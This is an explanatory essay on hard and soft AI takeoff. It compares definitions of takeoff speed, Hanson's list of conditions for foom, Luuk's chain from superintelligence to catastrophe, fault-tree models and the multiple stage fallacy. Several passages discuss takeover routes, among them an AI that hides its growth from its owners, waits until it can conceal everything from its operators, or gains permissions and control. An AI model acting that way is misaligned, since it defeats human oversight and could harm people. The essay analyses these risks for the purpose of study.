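# Hard and soft AI takeoff: what a sudden transition would require, and what its speed means for human influence

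## What hard and soft takeoff mean

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Writers call a takeoff hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so most of the debate is about forecasts. The debate matters mainly because the speed of a takeoff affects how long people would have to notice what was happening and respond.

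The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

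Good's loop works whether each generation of machines needs ten years or an afternoon to design its successor, so his argument doesn't establish how fast the transition would be. The definition also doesn't settle how large each improvement will be, and a series of ever smaller improvements might level off. The loop, in which AI systems help design better AI systems that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the escalating rise in capability that such a loop could drive.

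### Definitions by the clock and by the economy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, sets out the three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks seems to fall between fast and moderate. Other writers divide takeoffs differently. The reference page on takeoff at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, has only two classes and counts a takeoff of some months, which Bostrom would call moderate, as hard.

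Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, had been less precise about timing. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), he described recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, and compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He expected this process either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", a word that imitates the sound of an explosion. He thought a gentle course between the two was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He declined to put numbers on the trajectory, though elsewhere in the same debate he spoke of weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

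His opponent in that debate was the economist Robin Hanson. In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson (2008) took the claim to be that a single AI could grow "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or sixty doublings, at about one every three hours. Yudkowsky disagreed with this reading and replied that some years of work would first bring the AI to a critical point, and only from there would it improve itself strongly and sustainably. A day later, he added that a FOOM lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". So the writer most closely associated with hard takeoff did not regard a week as essential to it. He reasoned that human units of time have little relevance to a computer. A processor of the day could carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week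 and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason why an AI's development should fall within that narrow range.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead of by how long the AI takes to improve. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than ordinary growth. At 3 per cent growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years; doubling in four years requires 19 per cent a year. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, mostly because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before anybody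 builds the good one. He thought the disagreement was about what happens before very powerful AI exists. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, while his opponents expected the world to still look much like it did in 2018.

Tom Davidson proposed a definition between these in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point at which it could automate all of them. The definition uses economic weights but measures what AI could do, whether or not any firm has put it to work. Its starting point is well below human level, so Davidson would count as takeoff some of the progress that Bostrom would place before it.

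### What the word "hard" bundles together

Much of the trouble with these definitions is that people use "hard" to make several claims at once, and some of those claims can be true without the others. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith separated some of them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which set out a six-premise argument that AI systems seeking power could permanently disempower humanity. He put less weight than some authors on an extremely rapid escalation of AI capabilities, on recursive self-improvement, and on one actor coming to dominate the world. He also did not consider a discontinuous or concentrated takeoff essential to the case for concern, though he noted that people sometimes do.

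Speed and discontinuity are the easiest pair to confuse. A takeoff's speed is how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend. Suppose that the ability of AI systems, on some agreed scale, has doubled every two weeks for three years, and that going from human level to far beyond it takes six more doublings at the same rate. The takeoff then lasts twelve weeks, which is fast by almost anyone's standard, but it is continuous because anyone who had extended the curve would have forecast it to the week. A slow takeoff can also contain a discontinuity. One discovery might produce ten years' worth of progress overnight, after which the field returns to its old pace with most of the distance still to go.

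Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reserves the term discontinuity for a break in a curve that was already rising, and deals separately with the moment when a measure first rises above zero. Every new technology has such a moment, so counting them all would make discontinuities look far more common than they are.

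Concentration, or how far one actor pulls ahead of the rest, is a separate question, and it was central to the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. When they debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which one small team with a few new insights builds an AI that can reprogram itself and soon outstrips everyone. Hanson accepted that growth can change pace abruptly. He held that farming and industry had each made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster, within a very short time by historical standards. But he disputed that one small place could capture all the gains. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, he said, but it did not take over the world. An actor whose lead was large enough to dominate all others would have what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage.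 A takeoff could be abrupt without giving anyone that advantage, for instance if a dozen companies went through it side by side.

Concentration also affects how much the speed matters, because a two-year takeoff inside one project could stay secret and give the world no warning. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year FOOM became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he was still speaking of a local FOOM, inside one project, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult "but hardly unheard-of".

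Finally, definitions of takeoff speed differ in what they measure. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) insisted that it is the rate at which the intelligence of AI systems changes, not the rate at which the world changes. He concluded that if the designers had got the systems' values right, a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more foresight and skill. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the values being right, and Sarma himself allowed that a soft takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the design is flawed. But his distinction doesn't depend on his conclusion. AI might improve enormously inside a laboratory with little effect on the economy. It might also improve steadily for years and add little to world output until it is nearly able to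 replace human labour, and then add a great deal at once. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, describes this second course as slow in technological progress and fast in GDP.

### One growth path under two definitions

A reply in the discussion beneath *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives numbers for testing this. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. To complete the example, we can also assume that human output grows by 2 per cent a year and is 100 in year 0, the year AI output catches up with it.

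| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 92.4 | 1.2 | 93.6 | |
| −3 | 94.2 | 3.7 | 97.9 | 5% |
| −2 | 96.1 | 11.1 | 107.2 | 9% |
| −1 | 98.0 | 33.3 | 131.4 | 23% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 52% |
| 1 | 102 | 300 | 402 | 101% |

World output first doubles within a single year at about year 0, when it goes from 200 to 402. It had already more than doubled over the previous four years, from 93.6 to 200, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

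Bostrom's definition requires a start and an end point. Suppose AI reaches human level in year 0 and counts as superintelligent once it produces a hundred times what people did that year. Output is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, since a vast number of mediocre systems could produce as much as a few brilliant ones. If AI output triples every year, the transition takes a little over four years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Now suppose instead that, with everything up to year 0 unchanged, somebody then finds a design that takes the best systems from human level to far beyond it in five days. The takeoff is now fast by Bostrom's definition but still slow by Christiano's, because the four-year doubling was already complete by then.

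Whether Christiano would call a takeoff fast depends heavily on the rate of growth. If AI output grows tenfold every year instead of threefold, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output is only about 12 per cent of human output. World output has risen by roughly 22 per cent in the four years before that, so Christiano would have to call the takeoff fast. Yet because AI output has grown at the same rate throughout, it would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even though the change in world output would look like a shock.

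The two definitions can classify the same curve differently, so from here on, a hard takeoff is one that is very fast, taking days to months, and also breaks from earlier trends. A soft takeoff continues earlier trends and unfolds over years, even if growth becomes very fast by historical standards. The path in the table is soft, and the version with the five-day leap is hard. A takeoff that is fast but continues earlier trends meets only half of the definition of hard, so it is best to call it "fast but continuous".

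### Terms for measuring progress

Telling whether AI progress is breaking from its trend requires measures of AI's inputs and outputs. The main physical input is compute, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as the processing power, hardware and computational capacity required to develop and run AI systems. Developers use compute to train and run these systems, and to carry out the experiments that lead to the next ones.

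Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method gets the same result from half the compute, efficiency has doubled without any new hardware. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy combines hardware and algorithmic efficiency in a single quantity, "effective compute", which rises when developers buy more hardware or find better algorithms. The distinction matters for takeoff because an AI system that writes software can improve algorithms directly, whereas new hardware has to be manufactured.

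Two measures recur on the output side. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score for each AI system. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the systems together, so Epoch can compare an old system with a new one even if they have no benchmarks in common. The scale is constructed, so a system with twice the score is not twice as intelligent in any useful sense.

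METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a time horizon instead. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then have the AI system attempt the same tasks and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. The system may finish in minutes, or fail at something a person would find easy.

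## The argument that many conditions must hold at once

People use "hard takeoff" to make several claims at once, so a sceptic can separate them and ask how likely they are to all be true. A conjunction, which is a claim that is true only if several conditions all hold, can never be more probable than its least probable condition, and is usually less probable. Robin Hanson has argued against Yudkowsky's scenario in this way for years, and other writers have built formal models of how the conditions relate to one another.

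### Hanson's conditions

Hanson gives his most compact version of this argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Quillette. He was responding to a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. He discusses the fears behind the petition, starting with those he found most reasonable, and turns to foom near the end.

A sudden takeoff would require an AI system to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method. Hanson thinks such leaps are rare, because he reads history as mostly small steps. The new method must also work across a very wide range of tasks. A better way to search chess positions would not qualify, however large the gain, if it did nothing for chemistry or writing software. And the method must keep working over many orders of magnitude of improvement, whereas most methods eventually stop producing gains. An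 optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed up its own code once, but running it on itself again gains almost nothing.

The gains must then stay inside one project while the rest of the world fails to copy the method or find its own. Hanson (2017) had already described this condition in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. In his scenario, a small team makes a large innovation in the design of its AI, uses the improved AI to find further innovations, and within "hours to months" has a system more effective than the rest of the world put together at some key task, such as stealing resources or innovating. Hanson allowed that the jump might instead come from a threshold, where a somewhat larger system turns out far more capable than its size would suggest. But he thought one small team would still have to outpace everyone else, including other teams with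 similar AI, and that this doesn't follow from believing that machines will become much smarter than people or that a world full of such machines would grow much faster than ours.

Hanson's remaining conditions concern motives and oversight. The AI has to change from a tool that people use into an agent that pursues goals. Its goals have to change radically as it grows, since otherwise it would keep acting on roughly the values its makers chose and tested. And its owners have to miss all this, although they have good reason to watch the AI closely, because it earns them a lot of money and they are liable for any damage it does. He put the probability of the whole story at "much less than one percent".

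Some of these conditions are internal to the AI system, and others are external, involving the people and organisations around it. Some are conditions for a hard takeoff, which is over once AI is far beyond human ability, while others are conditions for the catastrophe that follows in Hanson's story.

| Condition | Where it lies | Does a hard takeoff need it? | Does the catastrophe need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
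| A far faster way to self-improve | Internal | Yes, unless a sudden jump has some other source | Yes |
| It works across many tasks | Internal | Yes | Yes |
| It works over many orders of magnitude | Internal | Yes, at least far enough to leave human ability well behind | Yes |
| The gains stay within one project | External | No | Yes, in Hanson's story |
| The AI becomes an agent | Internal | No | Yes, in Hanson's story |
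| The agent's goals change radically | Internal | No | Not if the goals were wrong from the start |
| The owners don't notice | External | Only if they would otherwise have stopped it | Only if they would otherwise have stopped it |

So a hard takeoff needs fewer than half of the conditions on the list. It could happen even if the owners noticed everything and approved. Hanson's "much less than one percent" is therefore an estimate for foom and what he expects it to involve, not the probability of a hard takeoff. In the same essay, he says a relatively sudden transition to an economy dominated by AI is likely enough to be worth insuring against, because most people might lose their ability to earn a living. Although Hanson counts as the sceptic, he expects very fast growth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to chart the debate about AI risk as a computer model, sums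 up his position as no intelligence explosion and no discontinuity, but an economy that eventually doubles every few weeks or months.

The condition about owners has caused the most argument. Hanson argued that an AI couldn't use superintelligence to hide its early growth from the people running it, because it would become superintelligent only after it had grown. His critics replied that owners could miss the early growth even if the AI weren't yet superintelligent. Developers often don't know what a new model can do until well after they have trained it, and serious faults in ordinary software can go unnoticed for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library that much of the internet relied on, went undiscovered for about two years, and Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, for about seven. These cases show that commercial testing misses important things. They are weaker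 evidence that owners would miss an increase of many orders of magnitude, because a system that was suddenly doing a thousand times as much work would probably show signs of it, unlike a dormant bug. Even owners who noticed their AI improving at an astonishing rate might well decide to let it continue.

None of the external conditions on Hanson's list is strictly necessary for a hard takeoff, but that is partly because the list is incomplete. For example, an AI might discover how to improve itself and then have to wait for chips, electricity or experimental results.

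### From superintelligence to catastrophe

Waiting for experiments is central to the argument of Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, starts at the point where a hard takeoff would end. He assumes that a superintelligent agent exists and asks what else would have to happen for it to bring about a catastrophe quickly. By "quickly" he means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and by "slowly" he means over months or years. His chain has six links:

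- **T1.** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2.** The agent either has all the knowledge it needs (T2a) or lacks some of it (T2b).
- **T3.** If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4.** It turns its knowledge into control, which means the permissions, access and authority to act, either quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5.** Knowledge and control together make it competent to cause a catastrophe.
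- **T6.** It misuses that competence quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold and the agent either starts with enough knowledge (T2a) or gets it quickly (T2b and T3a).

Luuk finds three routes through the chain. In the first, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and the agent only has to get past a narrow barrier of permissions. The second is entirely digital, such as breaking into networks or manipulating financial systems, so the agent can learn by trial and error at computer speed. The third requires the agent to invent something physical, such as a new pathogen or material. Luuk thinks the fast version of this route fails, because even a superintelligent agent has to wait for experiments. He points out that a promising drug takes days or weeks to synthesise, weeks or months to test for toxicity, and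 years to put through clinical trials.

He also considers the objection that a good enough reasoner could work out the answers from existing data. He replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. The example is slightly awkward for him because scientists need a high standard of proof before they accept a result, whereas an agent that wants to build something only has to be confident enough to try. It might act on a theory it had never confirmed, and test the theory by seeing whether the device worked. But building and trying out the device would still take time, so the agent would need fewer experiments but would still need some.

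Luuk describes his conditions as sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary, and mentions that a catastrophe could also come about by accident, for instance if an experiment set off a runaway process. If the conditions are sufficient, the probability that they all hold is a minimum for the probability of a catastrophe. Showing that they are unlikely to hold together would therefore show that a catastrophe is unlikely only if they were also necessary. Elsewhere in the paper, Luuk does write of them as requirements for fast escalation. That stronger claim would support the sceptical conclusion, but he would have to defend it against every conceivable alternative route.

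#### How much faster a better searcher can be

Luuk also tries to put a limit on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. Imagine an agent choosing which of many hypotheses to test next, when only a fraction r of them are productive. With probability β the agent picks the best one available. Otherwise, it picks at random, and its random pick is productive with probability r. So the chance that its next test is productive is

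π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

β is Luuk's measure of intelligence. If tests always take the same time, an agent with a high β makes progress faster than one with a low β by the ratio of the two chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r].

Suppose the better agent has a β of 0.9, the ordinary one has a β of 0.1, and 5 per cent of hypotheses are productive. The better agent's chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and the ordinary agent's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the better agent is about 6.2 times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, the advantage falls to about 1.7, since even random guesses often succeed. As the productive share approaches zero, the advantage rises towards 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

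Luuk then simulated agents searching through a hundred real hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. In most cases, the real hypotheses were mixed with a large number of useless ones. He ran each kind of agent a hundred times in six settings. A test took one unit of time in the digital settings and a hundred in the physical ones. Two settings added ten gates, where the agent had to wait for authorisation. The table gives the average time agents took to make all the progress open to them.

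| Setting | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little initial knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little initial knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
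| The same with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The top two rows show what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. When there are few useless hypotheses, everyone finishes quickly and intelligence hardly matters. When there are many, the superintelligent agent is far ahead, but mainly because the ordinary agent has slowed down, while the superintelligent agent's own time barely changes. A big advantage over humans therefore does not guarantee rapid progress in absolute terms, and people who argue for a fast takeoff sometimes infer the second from the first without noticing.

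This is a useful distinction, but several of the numerical results come straight from the assumptions. A perfect searcher, with a β of 1, finishes in 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. The physical task takes about 96 times as long mainly because Luuk assumed that each physical test takes a hundred times as long, though the physical problems are also somewhat more tangled. The ceiling on the speed-up also follows from an assumption. Since β is a probability, it can't be more than 1, so if the ordinary agent has a β of 0.1, as Luuk assumes, no agent can be more than ten times as fast. If the ordinary agent has a β of 0.009 instead, the superintelligent agent finishes the digital task about 55 times as fast. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so we can't tell from the formula which of these is closer to the truth.

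Luuk concludes that the gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is right as a ratio: in the digital setting, the superintelligent agent takes nearly five times as long with the gates, and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But the superintelligent agent loses less time, 41 units compared with 56. Its ratio is higher because it takes much less time without the gates, and even with them it is still almost three times as fast as the ordinary agent.

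A more serious limitation for a debate about takeoff is that β stays the same throughout each run. Luuk suggests that the model captures recursive self-improvement in miniature, because confirming one hypothesis can open up others. However, opening up new hypotheses does not make an agent better at choosing between them, and recursive self-improvement would consist of getting better at that sort of thing. An agent also cannot make its tests shorter. Luuk calls the fixed length of tests his model's strongest structural commitment and accepts that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, which his simulation leaves out.

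Thinking and testing are still different bottlenecks, and faster thinking relieves only one of them. How far this counts against a hard takeoff depends on what has to be tested. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest for digital problems, and much of the work of improving an AI is digital, such as changing an algorithm and running it to see whether it is better. So the need for testing would do more to slow a superintelligent AI trying to build new physical technology than to stop an AI from becoming superintelligent. By the same reasoning, Luuk advises restricting what AI systems can do and know before worrying about how intelligent they are.

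### More than one way to get there

Hanson's list has a single starting point, a new way for an AI to improve itself. If a takeoff could become hard in other ways, the list understates the probability of a hard takeoff. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) show how this works using fault trees, a method from the safety analysis of nuclear power plants. The analyst puts the accident at the top of the tree and traces it down to its causes. An AND gate means every cause below it has to occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

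At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree is a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, and below it are six conditions under AND gates:

- superintelligence through recursive self-improvement is possible;
- people build an AI that is able to start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

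So far this looks much like Hanson's argument. Further down, though, an OR gate gives three routes to a hard takeoff. The AI might already have a great deal of hardware available to it, it might rapidly develop faster hardware, or it might rapidly develop better software. Only the software route resembles the story Hanson tells. Barrett and Baum also include slower versions of all three routes, which lead to a soft takeoff and then to the same catastrophe. Catastrophe in their tree therefore doesn't require a hard takeoff, and an argument that a hard takeoff is improbable would apply to only one branch.

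Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. They also drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" where they could not tell whether several safety measures would all have to fail or whether one failure would be enough. As this uncertainty shows, much of the disagreement is about the structure of the problem, even before anyone estimates probabilities.

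*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a model in which AI capability can jump without any self-improvement. This could happen if only a few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one accounts for much of the remaining progress, or if the last piece makes everything else work, like a missing gear. The post's example of the second case is whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire human brain on a computer. An emulation that is 99 per cent complete presumably has far less than 99 per cent of the abilities of a finished one. The model treats an intelligence explosion as a separate possibility, which could come through software or hardware. The software route requires that improvements do not get steeply harder, that there is no ceiling just above human ability, and that progress depends more on intelligence than on physical processes that cannot be sped up. On the hardware route,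 AI systems that do research design better chips, which allow more of these systems to run and improve the chips further, even if no individual system becomes more intelligent.

Each route thus requires only a few conditions to hold together, and a hard takeoff needs only one route to work. This describes the problem better than a single list of conditions that must all hold. But a route to an intelligence explosion isn't necessarily a route to a hard takeoff. The model allows for an explosion that comes only after a period of slower growth beyond human level, and the post describes Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes therefore wouldn't give the probability of a hard takeoff.

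### Multiplying the probabilities

Even with a single route, multiplying the separate probabilities of several conditions can greatly understate the chance that they all hold, if they share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that five conditions depend on a common cause that has a probability of 0.4. If the cause occurs, each condition holds with a probability of 0.85, independently of the others. If it doesn't occur, none of them holds. Each condition therefore has an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.34⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. But the true probability that all five hold is 0.4 × 0.85⁵, or about 18 per cent, which is nearly forty times as high.

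The mistake is to multiply as though the conditions were independent. The correct rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and so on for longer lists. In the example, whichever condition we take first has a probability of 0.34. Once we suppose that it holds, we know that the common cause has occurred, so the probability of each of the other four goes up to 0.85. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.85⁴ gives 18 per cent again.

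Some of Hanson's conditions probably have a common cause. If intelligence rests on a few general principles, whoever discovers one might get a method that is fast, broad and able to go a long way. If intelligence is a collection of thousands of separate tricks, all three are unlikely together. Speed also makes secrecy easier. Hanson observes that powerful technologies "long kept secret" within one project are rare, but a three-week takeoff would have to be kept secret for only three weeks. Some conditions may instead make others less likely, which would weaken the case for a hard takeoff. A method that needed huge amounts of compute would be harder to conceal, and the larger the gains, the less likely it is that the owners would notice nothing.

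All the conditions must still hold at once. In the example, the joint probability of 18 per cent is well below the 34 per cent for any one condition, and it depends heavily on the 40 per cent for the common cause. If the common cause had a probability of only 1 per cent, the joint probability would drop to about 0.4 per cent. Hanson could accept everything in the last few paragraphs and reply that a breakthrough which delivers speed, breadth and range together hardly ever happens. He would then be relying on the historical evidence about breakthroughs, and the number of conditions would matter much less.

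#### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that such lists tend to make an outcome look less likely than it is, even when the probabilities are multiplied correctly. His main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Trump won the nomination. According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way forget to assume, when they estimate a late stage, that all the earlier ones succeeded. Even those who know the rule adjust too little, because it is hard to imagine how different the world and their own beliefs would be if several surprising things had already happened. He adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, and that they treat some stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them.

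Reluctance to give any stage a high probability can greatly lower the estimate for the whole scenario. If each of six stages gets a cautious-sounding 70 per cent, the total is 12 per cent. Splitting the same scenario into twelve stages, again at 70 per cent each, lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Arbital's explanatory article *Multiple stage fallacy* works backwards from the prediction markets, which put Trump's chances of winning the nomination at 75 per cent in late March. That figure implies about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance of then getting through the convention. Somebody who proposed those two numbers without citing a market would have sounded overconfident.

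This is a fair warning about how people estimate, but giving up on stages would be an overreaction. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and there's no other way to calculate the probability of a conjunction from its parts. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chances of success for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) by breaking the process into steps. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he called what Yudkowsky had described a way to "screw up predictive modeling", which leaves open that such modeling can be done properly. People who aren't sceptics use stages too, as in Carlsmith's six-premise argument that AI systems might seize power.

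It is hard to say whether Hanson commits the fallacy, because he gave no separate probabilities. His estimate doesn't require extreme ones. If each of seven conditions has even odds given the ones before, the chance that all seven hold is about 0.8 per cent, so odds a little worse than even would give "much less than one percent". The question is whether he would still give those odds after supposing that the earlier conditions had been met. If an AI had just found a very fast, very general way to improve itself and nobody outside the project knew, he might still think it a toss-up whether the AI would become an agent, because he doubts that capable AIs naturally become agents, and that doubt doesn't obviously depend on how fast they improve.

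Alternative routes make a hard takeoff more likely, but by less than their number suggests. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error, in which someone makes an event look probable by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each. If ten independent routes to a hard takeoff each have a true probability of 3 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 26 per cent. Rounding each probability up to 10 per cent raises that chance to 65 per cent. Positive correlation makes it more likely that all the conditions in a list will hold, but less likely that at least one of several routes will succeed. Barrett and Baum's three routes could all fail for the same reason, for example if further improvements in AI turned out to be extremely hard to find.

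### Is a soft takeoff the real conjunction?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reverse the argument and say that a slow takeoff is what requires many conditions to hold at once. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. In an online discussion, one participant reconstructed the conditions Yudkowsky would see in this definition. World output must eventually double within a single year, which is not certain. Before that, it must be technically possible to build AI that transforms the economy without being superintelligent, and this AI must not lead to superintelligence in less than four years. People must decide to build it, businesses must find profitable uses for it across much of the economy, and regulators must allow those uses. By this reckoning, the probability of a slow takeoff was far below 30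 per cent.

The objection works against anyone who thinks that conjunctions are a problem only for the other side. Any sufficiently precise story about the future is a conjunction, and Christiano's definition is precise. But the replies that help the hard-takeoff side against Hanson work equally well here. Several of these conditions are correlated, because if AI is useful enough to double world output in four years, a great many people will want to build it, use it and lobby for permission to do so. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would commit the fallacy that Yudkowsky named.

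A takeoff that is not slow is also not necessarily hard. If regulators kept AI out of most of the economy for good, world output might never double within a year, and the takeoff would be neither slow nor fast by Christiano's definition. Another participant in the same discussion, guessing at Yudkowsky's odds, set aside 15 per cent for "something else". The conditions about business and regulation matter only because Christiano measures takeoff by economic output, and they would be irrelevant under a definition based on what AI can do.

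On such a definition, the case against a soft takeoff needs another basis. Yudkowsky's candidate is his 2008 claim that a gentle course would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki entry, quotes his image of a "soft takeoff keyhole" that the system would have to fly through. A reader objected at the time that Yudkowsky had also said nobody could calculate the path of a hard takeoff, so he had no basis for calling any part of it unlikely. The reply was that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole in space that it must pass through to hit the Earth. This is true, but astronomers can estimate the size of that keyhole because they know the law of gravity. A similar estimate for AI would require knowing how quickly the returns to AI research diminish and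 how long each round of improvement takes.

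## Historical evidence for gradual and sudden change

Nobody knows those quantities in advance, so people on both sides have argued from precedent. Those who expect a soft takeoff mostly cite the history of technology, where most inventions are only slightly better than what came before. Those who expect a hard takeoff cite human evolution and a few inventions, such as the atomic bomb, that seemed to arrive suddenly.

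### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff needs two premises. He assumes that a slightly worse version usually comes first, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would itself transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Almost everyone can accept the first premise, so the argument mainly depends on the second.

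He expects AI development to pass through the intermediate steps mainly because of competition. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Individual projects may still improve suddenly when they learn a trick that others already know, but the leading projects have used up the easy tricks. He therefore expects big jumps mostly in fields where few people have tried hard. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected trillions before any takeoff.

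He also said he would move closer to the other side if, for example, research spending jumped from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year. And he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. His expectation of gradual change thus depends on people using each improvement soon after it becomes available.

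In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and then debated him in an online chat. He accepted that powerful technologies have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology has anything close to 95 per cent of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but of little use to anyone. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. Conditions outside the technology can also create thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait to act until it could hide everything, so a small gain in ability could produce a large change in behaviour.

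Bitcoin is weaker evidence for sudden change than it seems. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes cryptocurrency as still small and hard to use in 2010 and a big industry only by 2020. An invention can appear without close predecessors and still take ten years to matter. The nuclear reactor is a better example for Yudkowsky, because crossing its physical threshold has an immediate effect.

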